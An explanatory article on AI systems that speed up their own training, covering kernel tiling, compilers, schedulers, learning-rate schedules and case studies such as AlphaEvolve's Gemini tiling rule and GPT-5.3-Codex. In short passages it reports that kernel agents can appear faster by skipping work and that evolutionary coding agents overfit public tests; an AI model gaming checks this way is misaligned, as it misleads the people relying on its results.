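# AI models that improve their own training: kernels, compilers, schedulers and training recipes

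## How a large model is trained and where the time goes

AI companies now use their own models to write and tune parts of the software that trains the next models. That software includes kernels, which are small programs that do work such as multiplying matrices on a chip, compilers that translate a model's code, schedulers that assign machines, and the recipe that sets how fast a model learns at each point in its training. Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so even a one percent saving is worthwhile. The savings might also compound if a more efficient run leaves room for a better model, which then finds the next saving sooner. The possible savings depend on where the time in a training run goes.

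### One training step

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes the text as tokens, which are pieces of roughly a word or less. Training repeats a cycle called the training step. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on many chips, divides this step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token in a batch, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass works through the model's layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The optimizer then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

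Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), counts two big multiplications per layer in the forward pass of a simplified model. It counts four in the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the layer's inputs and its parameters. This explains the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that each token takes about six operations per parameter, with two in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass.

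Thousands of chips share the work. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own slice of the batch. Before the update, the chips add up their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. Most of this exchange can happen during the backward pass, provided each chip has enough computation to last as long as the exchange. For Google's TPU v5p chip, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the minimum at 2,550 tokens per chip when the gradients travel along one axis of the network, and 850 when they travel along all three.

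Large models need more traffic between chips than this, because their parameters don't fit on one chip. Mixture-of-experts models add another kind, because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and has to travel to the chips that hold them and back. NVIDIA, which sells both the chips and the networking, says that communication increasingly determines how well such models scale.

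Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a base model with about a trillion parameters, of which each token uses 35 billion. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens in batches of 134 million, using 8,192 NVIDIA GB200 chips. That comes to about 224,000 steps, with each chip processing about 16,000 tokens per step.

### Kernels and the cost of moving data

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip (a GPU, or one of Google's TPUs). A training step runs a long series of kernels. Yu, Zang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs*, that most of the running time goes to matrix multiplication and to attention, in which each token draws on other tokens in the text. They add that the quality of the kernels often affects overall throughput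 more than the chip's peak speed does.

The arithmetic is often not what makes a kernel slow. A chip keeps most of its data in a large memory and computes out of a much smaller, faster one. On a TPU the small memory supplies data about 22 times as quickly, by the estimate in How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, but everything has to come across from the large memory first. So there are two times to compare, and How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* sets them out:

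- arithmetic time = operations ÷ operations per second
- transfer time = bytes moved ÷ bytes per second

A chip can usually compute and transfer data at the same time, so a well-built kernel takes about as long as the slower of the two. Google's TPU v5e can perform 197 trillion operations and load 0.82 trillion bytes per second, so a kernel has to do about 240 operations per byte loaded to keep the arithmetic units busy. For GPUs the figure is closer to 300. The dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, does half an operation per byte. Better programming can't raise that ratio, because the dot product uses each number only once.

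Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, and tiling reduces how often a kernel has to load it. The product of two 4×4 matrices has 16 entries, each of which takes four multiplications, so 64 in all. A kernel that computes one entry at a time loads a row of four numbers and a column of four numbers for each, which makes 16 × 8 = 128 loads. If it instead computes the product in four 2×2 blocks, or tiles, it loads two rows and two columns for each tile, which is 16 numbers. The four tiles together take 64 loads, half as many, for the same 64 multiplications.

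For N×N matrices and square tiles of side b, the kernel loads 2N³/b numbers, so doubling b halves the traffic. The table applies this formula to two 4,096×4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on a TPU v5e. It leaves out writing the result back, which adds little.

| Tile side | Operations per byte | Data loaded | Transfer time | Arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no tiling) | 0.5 | 275 GB | 335 ms | 0.70 ms |
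| 128 | 64 | 2.1 GB | 2.6 ms | 0.70 ms |
| 256 | 128 | 1.1 GB | 1.3 ms | 0.70 ms |
| 512 | 256 | 0.54 GB | 0.65 ms | 0.70 ms |

Once tiles reach 512, the arithmetic takes longer than the transfers, and the chip is busy nearly all the time. Moving each matrix only once would give N/3 operations per byte, or about 1,365 here, according to the formula in MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*.

Fast memory limits tile size because it has to hold both the pieces in use and the next pieces being loaded. Some matrix shapes also waste space. The XLA compiler arranges TPU data in blocks of 128 by 8 and fills any gaps with padding (Google Cloud, *Cloud TPU performance guide*), so a dimension of 130 where the block is 128 wide takes up two blocks and leaves almost half the space empty. The best tile therefore depends on the matrices and the chip, and a good general rule for choosing it is hard to write by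 hand. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, found such a rule for a kernel used to train Gemini (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

### Compilers and cluster schedulers

Most researchers never write a kernel. They describe the model's mathematics in a framework such as JAX or PyTorch, and a compiler turns the description into instructions for the chip. XLA, the compiler Google uses for its TPUs, works in stages. It first produces a graph of high-level operations, which is where engineers start looking for slow spots, according to Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026). XLA also fuses operations, so one fused operation in the profiles displayed by OpenXLA's *HLO Op Profile Tool* can contain several simpler ones that act on each number separately.

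Fusing kernels reduces the data moved between the chip's two memories. Suppose one kernel adds a constant to every number in a matrix and a second kernel replaces the negative results with zero. Each kernel moves the matrix in and back out, so the matrix crosses between the memories four times. A fused kernel does both operations before moving the matrix back out, so the matrix crosses only twice. In its last stage, the compiler orders the machine instructions, down to what each unit of the chip does in each clock cycle. Google's *Advanced TPU Optimization with XProf* (2026) describes a tool for inspecting that order.

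When the standard software is too slow, engineers write their own kernels. In an earlier version of Microsoft AI's model, a stock PyTorch kernel in the expert layers used only 10% of the available memory bandwidth, and the company's replacement used about 80%. The whole training step ran just 3% faster, because the original kernel had taken up only a small part of its time.

A cluster scheduler decides which jobs run on which machines in a data center, and when. Placement matters for training because chips that exchange data at every step need to be close together on the network. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a 512-GPU job at random can make it two to three times slower.

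Machines also fail during a run. Microsoft AI used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the rest in reserve, but its run still lost 51 hours to restarts, repeated work and slowdowns. The company puts its "goodput", the ideal duration of the run divided by the actual one, at 90%. These figures imply that the run took about 510 hours, or three weeks.

### The learning rate and its schedule

Kernels, compilers and schedulers affect how quickly each training step runs, while the training recipe affects how much the model learns from each one. The recipe includes hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose and that training itself does not adjust. A hyperparameter schedule is a rule for changing such a setting during the run.

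The standard example is the learning rate, η, which scales the size of the optimizer's moves. In the simplest case:

new parameter = old parameter − η × gradient

(AdamW, the optimizer that Microsoft AI used, rescales the gradient first.) If the rate is too high the parameters overshoot and the loss can shoot up. If it is too low, the run spends steps on progress it could have had for fewer. Microsoft AI raised the rate steadily over the first 12 billion tokens, about 90 steps, to a peak of 2×10⁻⁴, and then lowered it along a cosine curve to 2×10⁻⁵:

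η(p) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πp)

Here p runs from 0 at the peak to 1 at the end, and halfway along the learning rate is 1.1×10⁻⁴. The final rate is a tenth of the peak. A hundredth is more common, but Microsoft AI found that the gentler decline gave better results after reinforcement learning. Such a choice is hard to derive from theory, and testing it requires actual training runs.

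### Utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves:

utilization = operations the model needs per step ÷ (step time × peak rate of all the chips)

The step time covers everything, including data loading, communication and the optimizer's update. The numerator includes only the operations the model needs. Chips that are short of memory often discard intermediate results and compute them again later, and this repeated work is not counted.

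In the Microsoft AI run, for example, each step processed 134 million tokens with 35 billion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 2.8×10¹⁹ operations. The 8,192 chips could do this in 1.4 seconds at their peak speed of 2.5×10¹⁵ operations a second each. Microsoft AI reports a utilization of about 20%, so a step took about seven seconds, which fits a run of three weeks. Utilization ended up between 20% and 22% for the three earlier versions of the model that the company ran on GB200 chips.

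These numbers are low compared with the target of more than 40% that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. Some of the gap is deliberate. Microsoft AI accepted slower kernels and communication so that identical runs would produce bit-for-bit identical models, which makes faults far easier to trace. Some of the gap comes from the model's design. When the company moved from 192 experts to 512 smaller ones and doubled the number of chips, utilization dropped from 22% to 16%, and engineers then raised it to 20%. No run reaches 100%, because H100 and B200 chips usually reach only 80 to 85% of their advertised peak, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. Even at 100%, a run now at 20% would be only five times faster on the same chips unless the model's arithmetic changed.

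### Faster computation and less computation

There are two ways to make training cheaper, and one formula holds both:

chip time = operations needed ÷ (peak rate × utilization)

Better kernels, compilers and schedulers do the same computation faster, which raises utilization. Better learning-rate schedules, optimizers, data and model designs reach the same result with less computation. Reductions in computation have no limit as obvious as 100% utilization, and some of the reported reductions are very large. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the open base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations.

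Microsoft AI measures savings in computation by training a series of baseline models of increasing size and fitting the curve L = A·C^(−α) + E to their losses. C is the computation spent, E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A and α come from the fit. The curve gives the computation the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss as a new design. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the computation the new design used, so a gain of 1.3 means the baseline would have needed 30% more.

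A design that needs fewer operations can still take longer to train. Microsoft AI tried a layout with experts in every layer, including one that all tokens share. Measured by operations, it was slightly better, with an efficiency gain of 1.03. Measured by training time, the gain was 0.82, a clear loss, because the layout ran less efficiently on the chips. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports a similar case from real runs on 64 GPUs, where one model led by operations and another led by hardware time because of its higher utilization.

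Lower utilization is sometimes well worth accepting for a more efficient model. Between the second and fourth versions of its model, Microsoft AI accepted a drop in utilization from 22% to 20%, while the efficiency gain rose to 1.69. By the formula, that still gives about 1.5 times as much model quality for the same chip time, where quality is measured by the computation the older design would have needed to match it. A saving in operations alone is a poor guide to how much chip time a run needs, so the run must also be timed.

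Speed is easy to score automatically, because a program can run the new kernel and the old one on the same inputs, check that the outputs agree, and time both. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes kernel work as a loop of proposing, compiling, testing and timing. The correctness test has to be strict, because a kernel can also run faster by skipping part of its work.

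## What counts as a model improving its own training

A coding agent that finds a faster kernel has not yet improved its own training. Engineers still have to adopt the kernel and train a model with it, and that model has to be one that the agent will later run on. Companies often announce results that stop short of this in much the same words as results that don't. A self-applied gain is an improvement that meets four conditions:

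1. An AI system produced the change.
2. The developer deployed the change, which means that it went into regular use.
3. A training run used it.
4. The model that came out of the run belongs to the same line as the system that found the change.

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule meets all four criteria. Gemini models wrote the rule, and Google trains Gemini with it. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, they said it had helped train "the large language models underlying AlphaEvolve itself".

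The phrase "its own training" is slightly imprecise, because a finished model can't speed up the run that produced it. The benefit nearly always goes to a successor. The exception is when an unfinished version helps with the rest of its own development, as OpenAI says early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex did.

### What each condition excludes

People were making training more efficient long before AI systems could help, and they still do. *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a recent example, the optimizer Muon, a community effort to which Flatiron mathematicians contributed. If human discoveries counted as "self-applied gain", the term would cover all progress in training efficiency, and we could not use it to identify what AI systems add.

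People can help, as long as the AI system comes up with the particular change that makes training more efficient. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) says that an AlphaEvolve customer has to supply a starting program and an evaluator, the automatic test that scores each candidate. People also choose the problem and decide whether to adopt the result. If a researcher decides that the learning rate should end at a tenth of its peak and has a model type the code, that doesn't count, because the researcher found the improvement.

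A speedup counts as a gain in training only once it is deployed; until then, it is a demonstration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model rewrites code that trains a small AI model, aiming to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Mythos Preview reached a speedup of about 52× in April 2026. This is good evidence of the model's skill, but no real training run became 52 times faster as a result. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

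A change can also go into regular use without affecting training. AI companies spend a lot of computing power on inference, which means running finished models for users. *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that Meta's kernel-writing agent of the same name raised the inference throughput of an advertising model by more than 60%. This makes the model cheaper to run but does not reduce the cost of training it. A faster inference kernel could still shorten reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates text and learns from the scores it receives. AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, is a mixed case because it frees computing power for jobs of every kind, and Google's figure for the saving, 0.7%, covers all of them.

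The requirement of a shared line ties these gains to the question of compounding. A line is a series of models from one developer in which each new model takes over the work of the last. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro, so if cheaper training leads to a better Gemini, it can also lead to a better AlphaEvolve. KernelEvolve raised the training throughput of an ads model by more than 25%, but GPT, Claude and Llama write its kernels, as Clark reports in *Import AI 439* (2026), and the ads model will never take over that work. Meta could therefore keep making its ads models cheaper to train without KernelEvolve getting better at finding kernels.

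### Related ideas

Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," it wrote, with data up to May 2026. A self-applied gain can be much smaller, such as one rule in one kernel, with people choosing the target, checking the result and doing the rest of the work on the next model. Anthropic found that Claude still fell well short of people in judging which goals to pursue, in both engineering and research. The tiling rule didn't require that judgment, since Google's engineers had already picked the kernel and the measure of success. Self-applied gains could therefore accumulate for years without full recursive self-improvement, though a system that built its successor unaided would presumably make many such changes.

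A learned optimizer replaces the hand-written update rule with a small neural network. For each parameter, the network takes in the gradient, often with some recent history, and outputs an update. Researchers train this network beforehand on many small training tasks so that it learns to produce updates that lead to a low loss. A language model that trains faster with a learned optimizer has benefited from a different AI system, much as Meta's ads model did. The definition would still cover a learned optimizer that helped train its own successor.

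Ordinary hyperparameter search doesn't need a trained AI system. A program might train twenty small models at twenty learning rates and keep the rate that gives the lowest loss. Some programs fit a statistical curve to the results so far and use it to choose the next setting, which shortens the search. In either case, producing a better language model does not improve the search program. But if a language model reads the results and proposes what to try next, a better model can improve the search. It might find the same learning rate in fewer runs, or suggest changing something that the search had left fixed.

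Models also train on text that they or their predecessors wrote. A developer can have a model attempt a thousand mathematics problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next version on them. This does not count as a model improving its own training, because the model only supplied data, and the kernels, the learning-rate schedule and the check stayed the same. The next version may still be much better, and in everyday language the model has improved itself. If the model had written a better check, that would change the training pipeline and could count.

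### AlphaTensor

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found new ways to multiply matrices. Since matrix multiplication makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training, this looks like an early case of AI speeding up AI training.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49 instead of 64. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for better methods into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products each entry of the answer needs. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table and corresponds to one multiplication. The player loses a point for every move, and the game ends when the whole table is zero. The moves of a finished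 game always form a correct algorithm, and a shorter game gives one with fewer multiplications.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 0 and 1 are the only numbers. Training a neural network requires ordinary numbers, so this result doesn't help with training.

In a more practical experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added measured running time to the score and had AlphaTensor search for ways to multiply 8,192×8,192 matrices on two chips, NVIDIA's V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2. They cut each matrix into 16 blocks. Multiplying two blocks takes about 4,000 times as many operations as adding them, so replacing one multiplication with several additions can save time. AlphaTensor's algorithms ran faster than Strassen's on both chips, even though they used the same number of multiplications and more additions, because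 the XLA compiler could fuse the extra additions efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

These were benchmarks, and Fawzi and colleagues report no training run that used the algorithms. Even if Google had later used them to train Gemini, AlphaTensor would not have improved its own training, because it is a separate network that plays one game and does not benefit from a better Gemini. The same is true of AlphaChip, another Google DeepMind system, which lays out circuits for the TPUs on which Gemini trains. AlphaTensor did learn from its own best games, but that is training on its own outputs, with a procedure that people had written.

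AlphaTensor is not a language model, but its network also multiplies matrices during training, so a second AlphaTensor trained with the first one's algorithms would have qualified. AlphaEvolve later designed a search procedure that found a 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so that algorithm would qualify if Google trained Gemini with it, but Novikov and colleagues present it as a result in mathematics.

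### Klarna's payment model

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported a much larger gain from AlphaEvolve than Google did for Gemini. Its engineering team, quoted by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, says AlphaEvolve doubled the throughput of one of the company's largest training pipelines and improved the model's quality. AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks. Klarna also had to keep its runs strictly reproducible, and Microsoft AI gave up some speed to do the same.

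Doubling throughput halves the time a run takes to process the same data, whereas the tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though. Klarna's team describes "deep architectural rewrites", and if these changed the model as well as the code around it, some of the gain may come from doing less computation rather than doing it faster. The starting points may also differ, since AlphaEvolve's tiling rule replaced one that Google's experts had designed for a heavily used kernel, and a less optimized pipeline would have left more room for improvement.

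Klarna's model is a transformer, according to Novikov and colleagues. Most language models share this design, but Klarna's model doesn't learn to write code. *Rex Lin*, Google Cloud's short biography of the data scientist who led the project at Klarna, mentions models trained on billions of payment events. A better model of payments can't propose better programs, so it doesn't improve AlphaEvolve.

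If we counted what Google may have learned from the project, or the chips it can buy with Klarna's fees, almost anything an AI company sells would be self-improvement. The same applies to Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software. AlphaEvolve made the company's models of the forces between atoms train about four times faster, but those models don't write code either.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), lists the following work:

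- Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run and to track patterns over its course. Codex also proposed fixes.
- Codex helped to diagnose test results, analyzed the quality of the model's interactions, and built applications that let researchers see how its behavior differed from that of earlier models.
- Engineers used Codex to optimize and adapt the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. They also used it to find context-rendering bugs and the cause of low cache hit rates.
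- The team used early versions to manage the model's deployment. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the size of GPU clusters to surges in traffic and kept response times stable.
- In alpha testing, the model wrote simple text-matching classifiers to estimate how often it asked for clarification, how users reacted and how far tasks progressed, ran them over all the session logs and reported the results. It also worked with a data scientist on new data pipelines and charts, and summarized findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

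Of all this, only the work on the training run is a clear candidate for a self-applied gain. The models clearly belong to the same line, since OpenAI says its team used early versions to improve the training of later ones. Fixing a bug can also count as a gain, because a run that stops less often finishes sooner. But OpenAI doesn't describe any fix that Codex proposed and engineers applied, and it gives no figure for training time saved. The 25% speedup in the announcement is for people using the model, and OpenAI attributes it to better infrastructure and inference software.

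On the same day, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". The threshold for "High" is the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer, according to the passage quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on the release. This is compatible with the announcement, because the threshold concerns how capable the model is, while the announcement describes what a team of researchers got done with the model's help. A model can help debug its own training run without being a good substitute for the person in charge of it.

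### Code that only saves labor

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. A lot of code at an AI company, such as code for dashboards or billing, has no direct effect on a training run. Even code inside the training pipeline may do exactly what an engineer's version would have done. The run may then start sooner, but it takes just as long and costs just as much.

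One way to tell whether a change improves the training run or only saves labor is to imagine removing it. Without AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, the Gemini kernel would go back to its old rule and training would take slightly longer. If an engineer replaced a model-written data loader with an equivalent one written by hand, the run would stay the same. The labor saved may well matter more to the pace of AI development than any kernel does, but it shows up in engineers' hours and the time between models, and is hard to trace to any single change.

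An incident at Anthropic is harder to classify. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. The fix mattered for training, but it only returned the jobs to their state before the upgrade and didn't make them any faster than they had been then. Anthropic also doesn't say which models the jobs were training.

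The table applies the four conditions to the main cases. "Unclear" means that the developer has not published enough to tell.

| Case | AI system produced it | Deployed | Used in training | Same line | Self-applied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve's rule for the Borg scheduler | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | In part |
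| GPT-5.3-Codex's help with its training run | Yes, but no specific fix named | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Likely, but undocumented |
| Claude's fix for crashing training jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Borderline |
| Claude's everyday code at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Some of it | Yes | Unclear; mainly saves labor |
| AlphaEvolve's changes to Klarna's pipeline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| KernelEvolve's kernels for training Meta's ads model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
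| AlphaTensor's matrix algorithms | Yes | None reported | None reported | No | No |
| Claude's speedups in Anthropic's test | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Muon | No | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | No |

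## AlphaEvolve and the Gemini training kernel

An evolutionary coding agent, a system that searches automatically for better programs, found the tiling rule for Gemini. Gemini models proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored each new version, and the best versions became starting points for further changes. Programmers were evolving programs long before language models existed, but they wrote the possible mutations by hand. A language model can suggest the sort of change a programmer would make, without anyone listing the allowed changes in advance.

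AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and its tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one CPU. It needed millions of samples from a language model, and larger models didn't improve the results. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file and needs only thousands of samples. Its tests can run for hours on accelerators, which matters for kernels because the only sure way to measure a TPU kernel's speed is to time it on a TPU.

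In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the drop from millions of samples to thousands "remarkable and unexpected". He was less convinced that AlphaEvolve's ability to work in any programming language was an advance, and found no sign of experiments in languages other than Python. However, the white paper by Novikov and colleagues describes a change to a TPU circuit written in the hardware language Verilog.

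### The search loop

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Special comments in the program mark the only blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be crude, with functions that just return a constant, as long as it runs. The evaluator is usually a Python function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. If the aim is to reduce running time, the score can be the negative of the running time.

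In outline, the search works like this:

```
database = starting program, with its scores
repeat until the budget runs out:
    choose a parent and some other programs from the database
    prompt = instructions + background + these programs and their scores
    edit   = reply of Gemini Flash or Gemini Pro to the prompt
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    for each test, from cheapest to most expensive:
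        score the child
        if the score is too low, stop testing it
    add the child and its scores to the database
return the best program found
```

**Building the prompt.** The parent is the program the model has to improve, and the other programs serve as inspiration. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers as background. AlphaEvolve can also randomly vary the prompt's wording, or have a language model write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

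**Proposing an edit.** The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash is faster, so it can produce more candidates, while Pro makes fewer but better suggestions. The model normally replies with pairs of code passages, one to find in the parent program and the other to replace it. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version with an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one with 86.2%. The model's edit increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six and switches to the AdamW optimizer.

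Most candidates are poor, so AlphaEvolve tries each one on small, quick tests before running the full set. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating one candidate. That work has to run in parallel, because improvements build on one another and a search that waits days for each score gets through very few generations.

AlphaEvolve chooses which earlier programs to build on from a database that balances quality with variety. Always starting from the best program would soon limit it to small variations on a single idea, while picking at random would direct most of its effort to weak programs. The database borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs by type and keeps the best of each, so a promising short program can survive alongside a faster long one. Island models keep several populations apart, which prevents an early success in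 one from taking over the others. Scoring programs on several measures also helps preserve variety, and Novikov and colleagues found that it often improved the result even when they cared about only one measure.

### Why tile sizes are hard to choose

Engineers wrote the Gemini kernel in Pallas, a JAX extension for custom kernels. As *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026) explains, Pallas gives them direct control over what a TPU moves between its memories and when. That control also means they must choose details such as tile sizes themselves. Pallas kernels skip much of the usual XLA compilation.

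Tiles don't have to be square, so a rule for matrix multiplication has to choose three numbers. The kernel takes an M×N tile of one matrix and an N×P tile of the other, multiplies them, and adds the product to an M×P tile of the result, which stays in fast memory until it is complete. Each such step takes 2MNP operations and loads N(M + P) numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each, this gives

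operations per byte = 2MNP ÷ 2N(M + P) = MP ÷ (M + P)

N cancels out. It affects the fast memory each step needs and the number of steps, but not the total data loaded. When M and P are both 512, the formula gives 256 operations per byte, just above the roughly 240 that keep a TPU v5e busy. If the second matrix has only 256 columns, a P above 256 would only add padding. With P at 256, M has to rise to 3,840 to reach 240 operations per byte. The result tile is then almost four times as large and may not fit in fast memory. Tile sizes that work well for one matrix shape can therefore work poorly for another.

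The formula also leaves out many factors. Novikov and colleagues mention the shapes that suit the chip's multiplication unit, the memory that neighboring operations need, any extra operations fused into the kernel, and compiler quirks.

Engineers usually deal with all this in one of two ways. One is autotuning, which means timing many combinations of tile sizes and keeping the fastest. If each of the three numbers can take eight values, there are 512 combinations to time for every matrix shape. *JAXBench* (2026), a set of test problems for TPU kernels, includes eight hand-written Pallas kernels for comparison, whose makers chose the block sizes by autotuning. One ran slower than the code XLA produced automatically, because it was tuned for a different attention pattern from the one in the test. Autotuning also interrupts research, since engineers have to repeat it whenever a matrix in the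 model changes shape.

The alternative is a heuristic, a short program that takes the matrix shapes and immediately returns tile sizes. It works for shapes nobody has timed, but writing a good one takes an expert a long time. Google used AlphaEvolve to automate the writing, though the search still needed many timings.

### The tiling experiment

Google automatically collected realistic input shapes from the kernel's users and used half of them in the search. The evaluator used each candidate rule to choose tile sizes for these shapes, then timed the kernel on real TPUs. AlphaEvolve tried to reduce the running time.

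The other half of the shapes tested whether the rule worked on shapes it had not evolved on. Without them, a rule could score well by storing the best tile sizes for each shape in the search, and be useless for any other. Evolutionary coding agents do overfit in this way. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) rescored programs that four open-source agents had evolved for programming contests, using the contests' private tests. Two of the four agents had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. In one case, the public score rose while the private result fell by 1,610 rating points.

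The evaluator didn't need to check the kernel's answers, because a tiling rule can't change what the kernel computes. Each entry of the result is a sum of products:

C(i, j) = A(i, 1)·B(1, j) + A(i, 2)·B(2, j) + … + A(i, K)·B(K, j)

Tile sizes determine which of these products the chip computes together and the order in which it adds them, but they don't change the products themselves. A bad rule can make the kernel slow, or choose tiles that don't fit in memory so that the kernel fails to run, but it can't make the kernel faster by skipping part of the work. Novikov and colleagues call this correctness "by construction". The result is mathematically the same for any tile sizes that run, but its last digits can differ because chips round as they add and the order can affect the rounding. A team that wants bit-for-bit identical runs, as Microsoft AI did, would have to keep the rule fixed.

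An agent that rewrites the kernel itself doesn't have this protection. *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai et al., 2026) describes a later Google system that writes entire TPU kernels. The system has to compare each kernel's output with that of a reference program, and it accepts differences within a tolerance of 0.01 for most tasks and up to 0.1 for some.

### The results

The kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the one Google's experts had designed. If that means a speedup of 1.23×, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%. Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%, because this kernel takes up only a small part of it.

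The 23% is an average "across all kernels", and Novikov and colleagues don't show how much the speedup varied between shapes. Some shapes may have gained far more than others, and a few could have become slower. The paper also doesn't give separate figures for the shapes used in the search and those held back, so the size of any overfitting is unknown. The 1% is less affected by both problems because it refers to Gemini's training as a whole, with its actual mix of shapes.

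The search also saved engineers' time. According to the white paper, it took days to do work that had previously taken several months of dedicated engineering, while the announcement by Novikov and colleagues puts the earlier figure at weeks of expert effort. The saving may recur with each new generation of chips, because the old tile sizes can be a bad fit. Speeding up kernel work for new hardware was one of the project's stated aims. This labor saving is separate from the 1%.

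### Which parts of AlphaEvolve matter

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve contribute to its results by running ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. They used two mathematical tasks, one on finding ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications and the other on kissing numbers. A kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in a given number of dimensions.

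| Part removed | What AlphaEvolve did instead | Matrix task | Kissing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Tested | Tested |
| Context | Left problem-specific background out of the prompt | Tested | Tested |
| Evolving instructions | Did without instructions written by a model | Tested | Not tested |
| Whole-file changes | Changed only the loss function | Tested | Not tested |
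| Larger models | Used a single small model | Tested | Not tested |

The full system did best in every comparison, averaged over three runs with different random seeds. In the comparison without evolution, AlphaEvolve did better on these tasks by building on earlier programs than by asking for fresh attempts at the original one.

The small-model comparison is the most relevant to self-improvement, because a better Gemini helps the search only if AlphaEvolve can make use of it. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve keeps improving as the underlying model improves. Their published ablation is limited evidence for this, because it compares one small model with one mixture of models on one mathematical problem. FunSearch got no benefit from larger models, so the effect evidently depends on how the system uses them.

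None of the ablations covered the tiling rule, so we don't know whether finding it required an evolutionary search, a large model, or even a language model. Novikov and colleagues don't report an obvious test, which would have been to keep the experts' rule and tune only the numbers in it, such as a size at which the rule switches to larger tiles.

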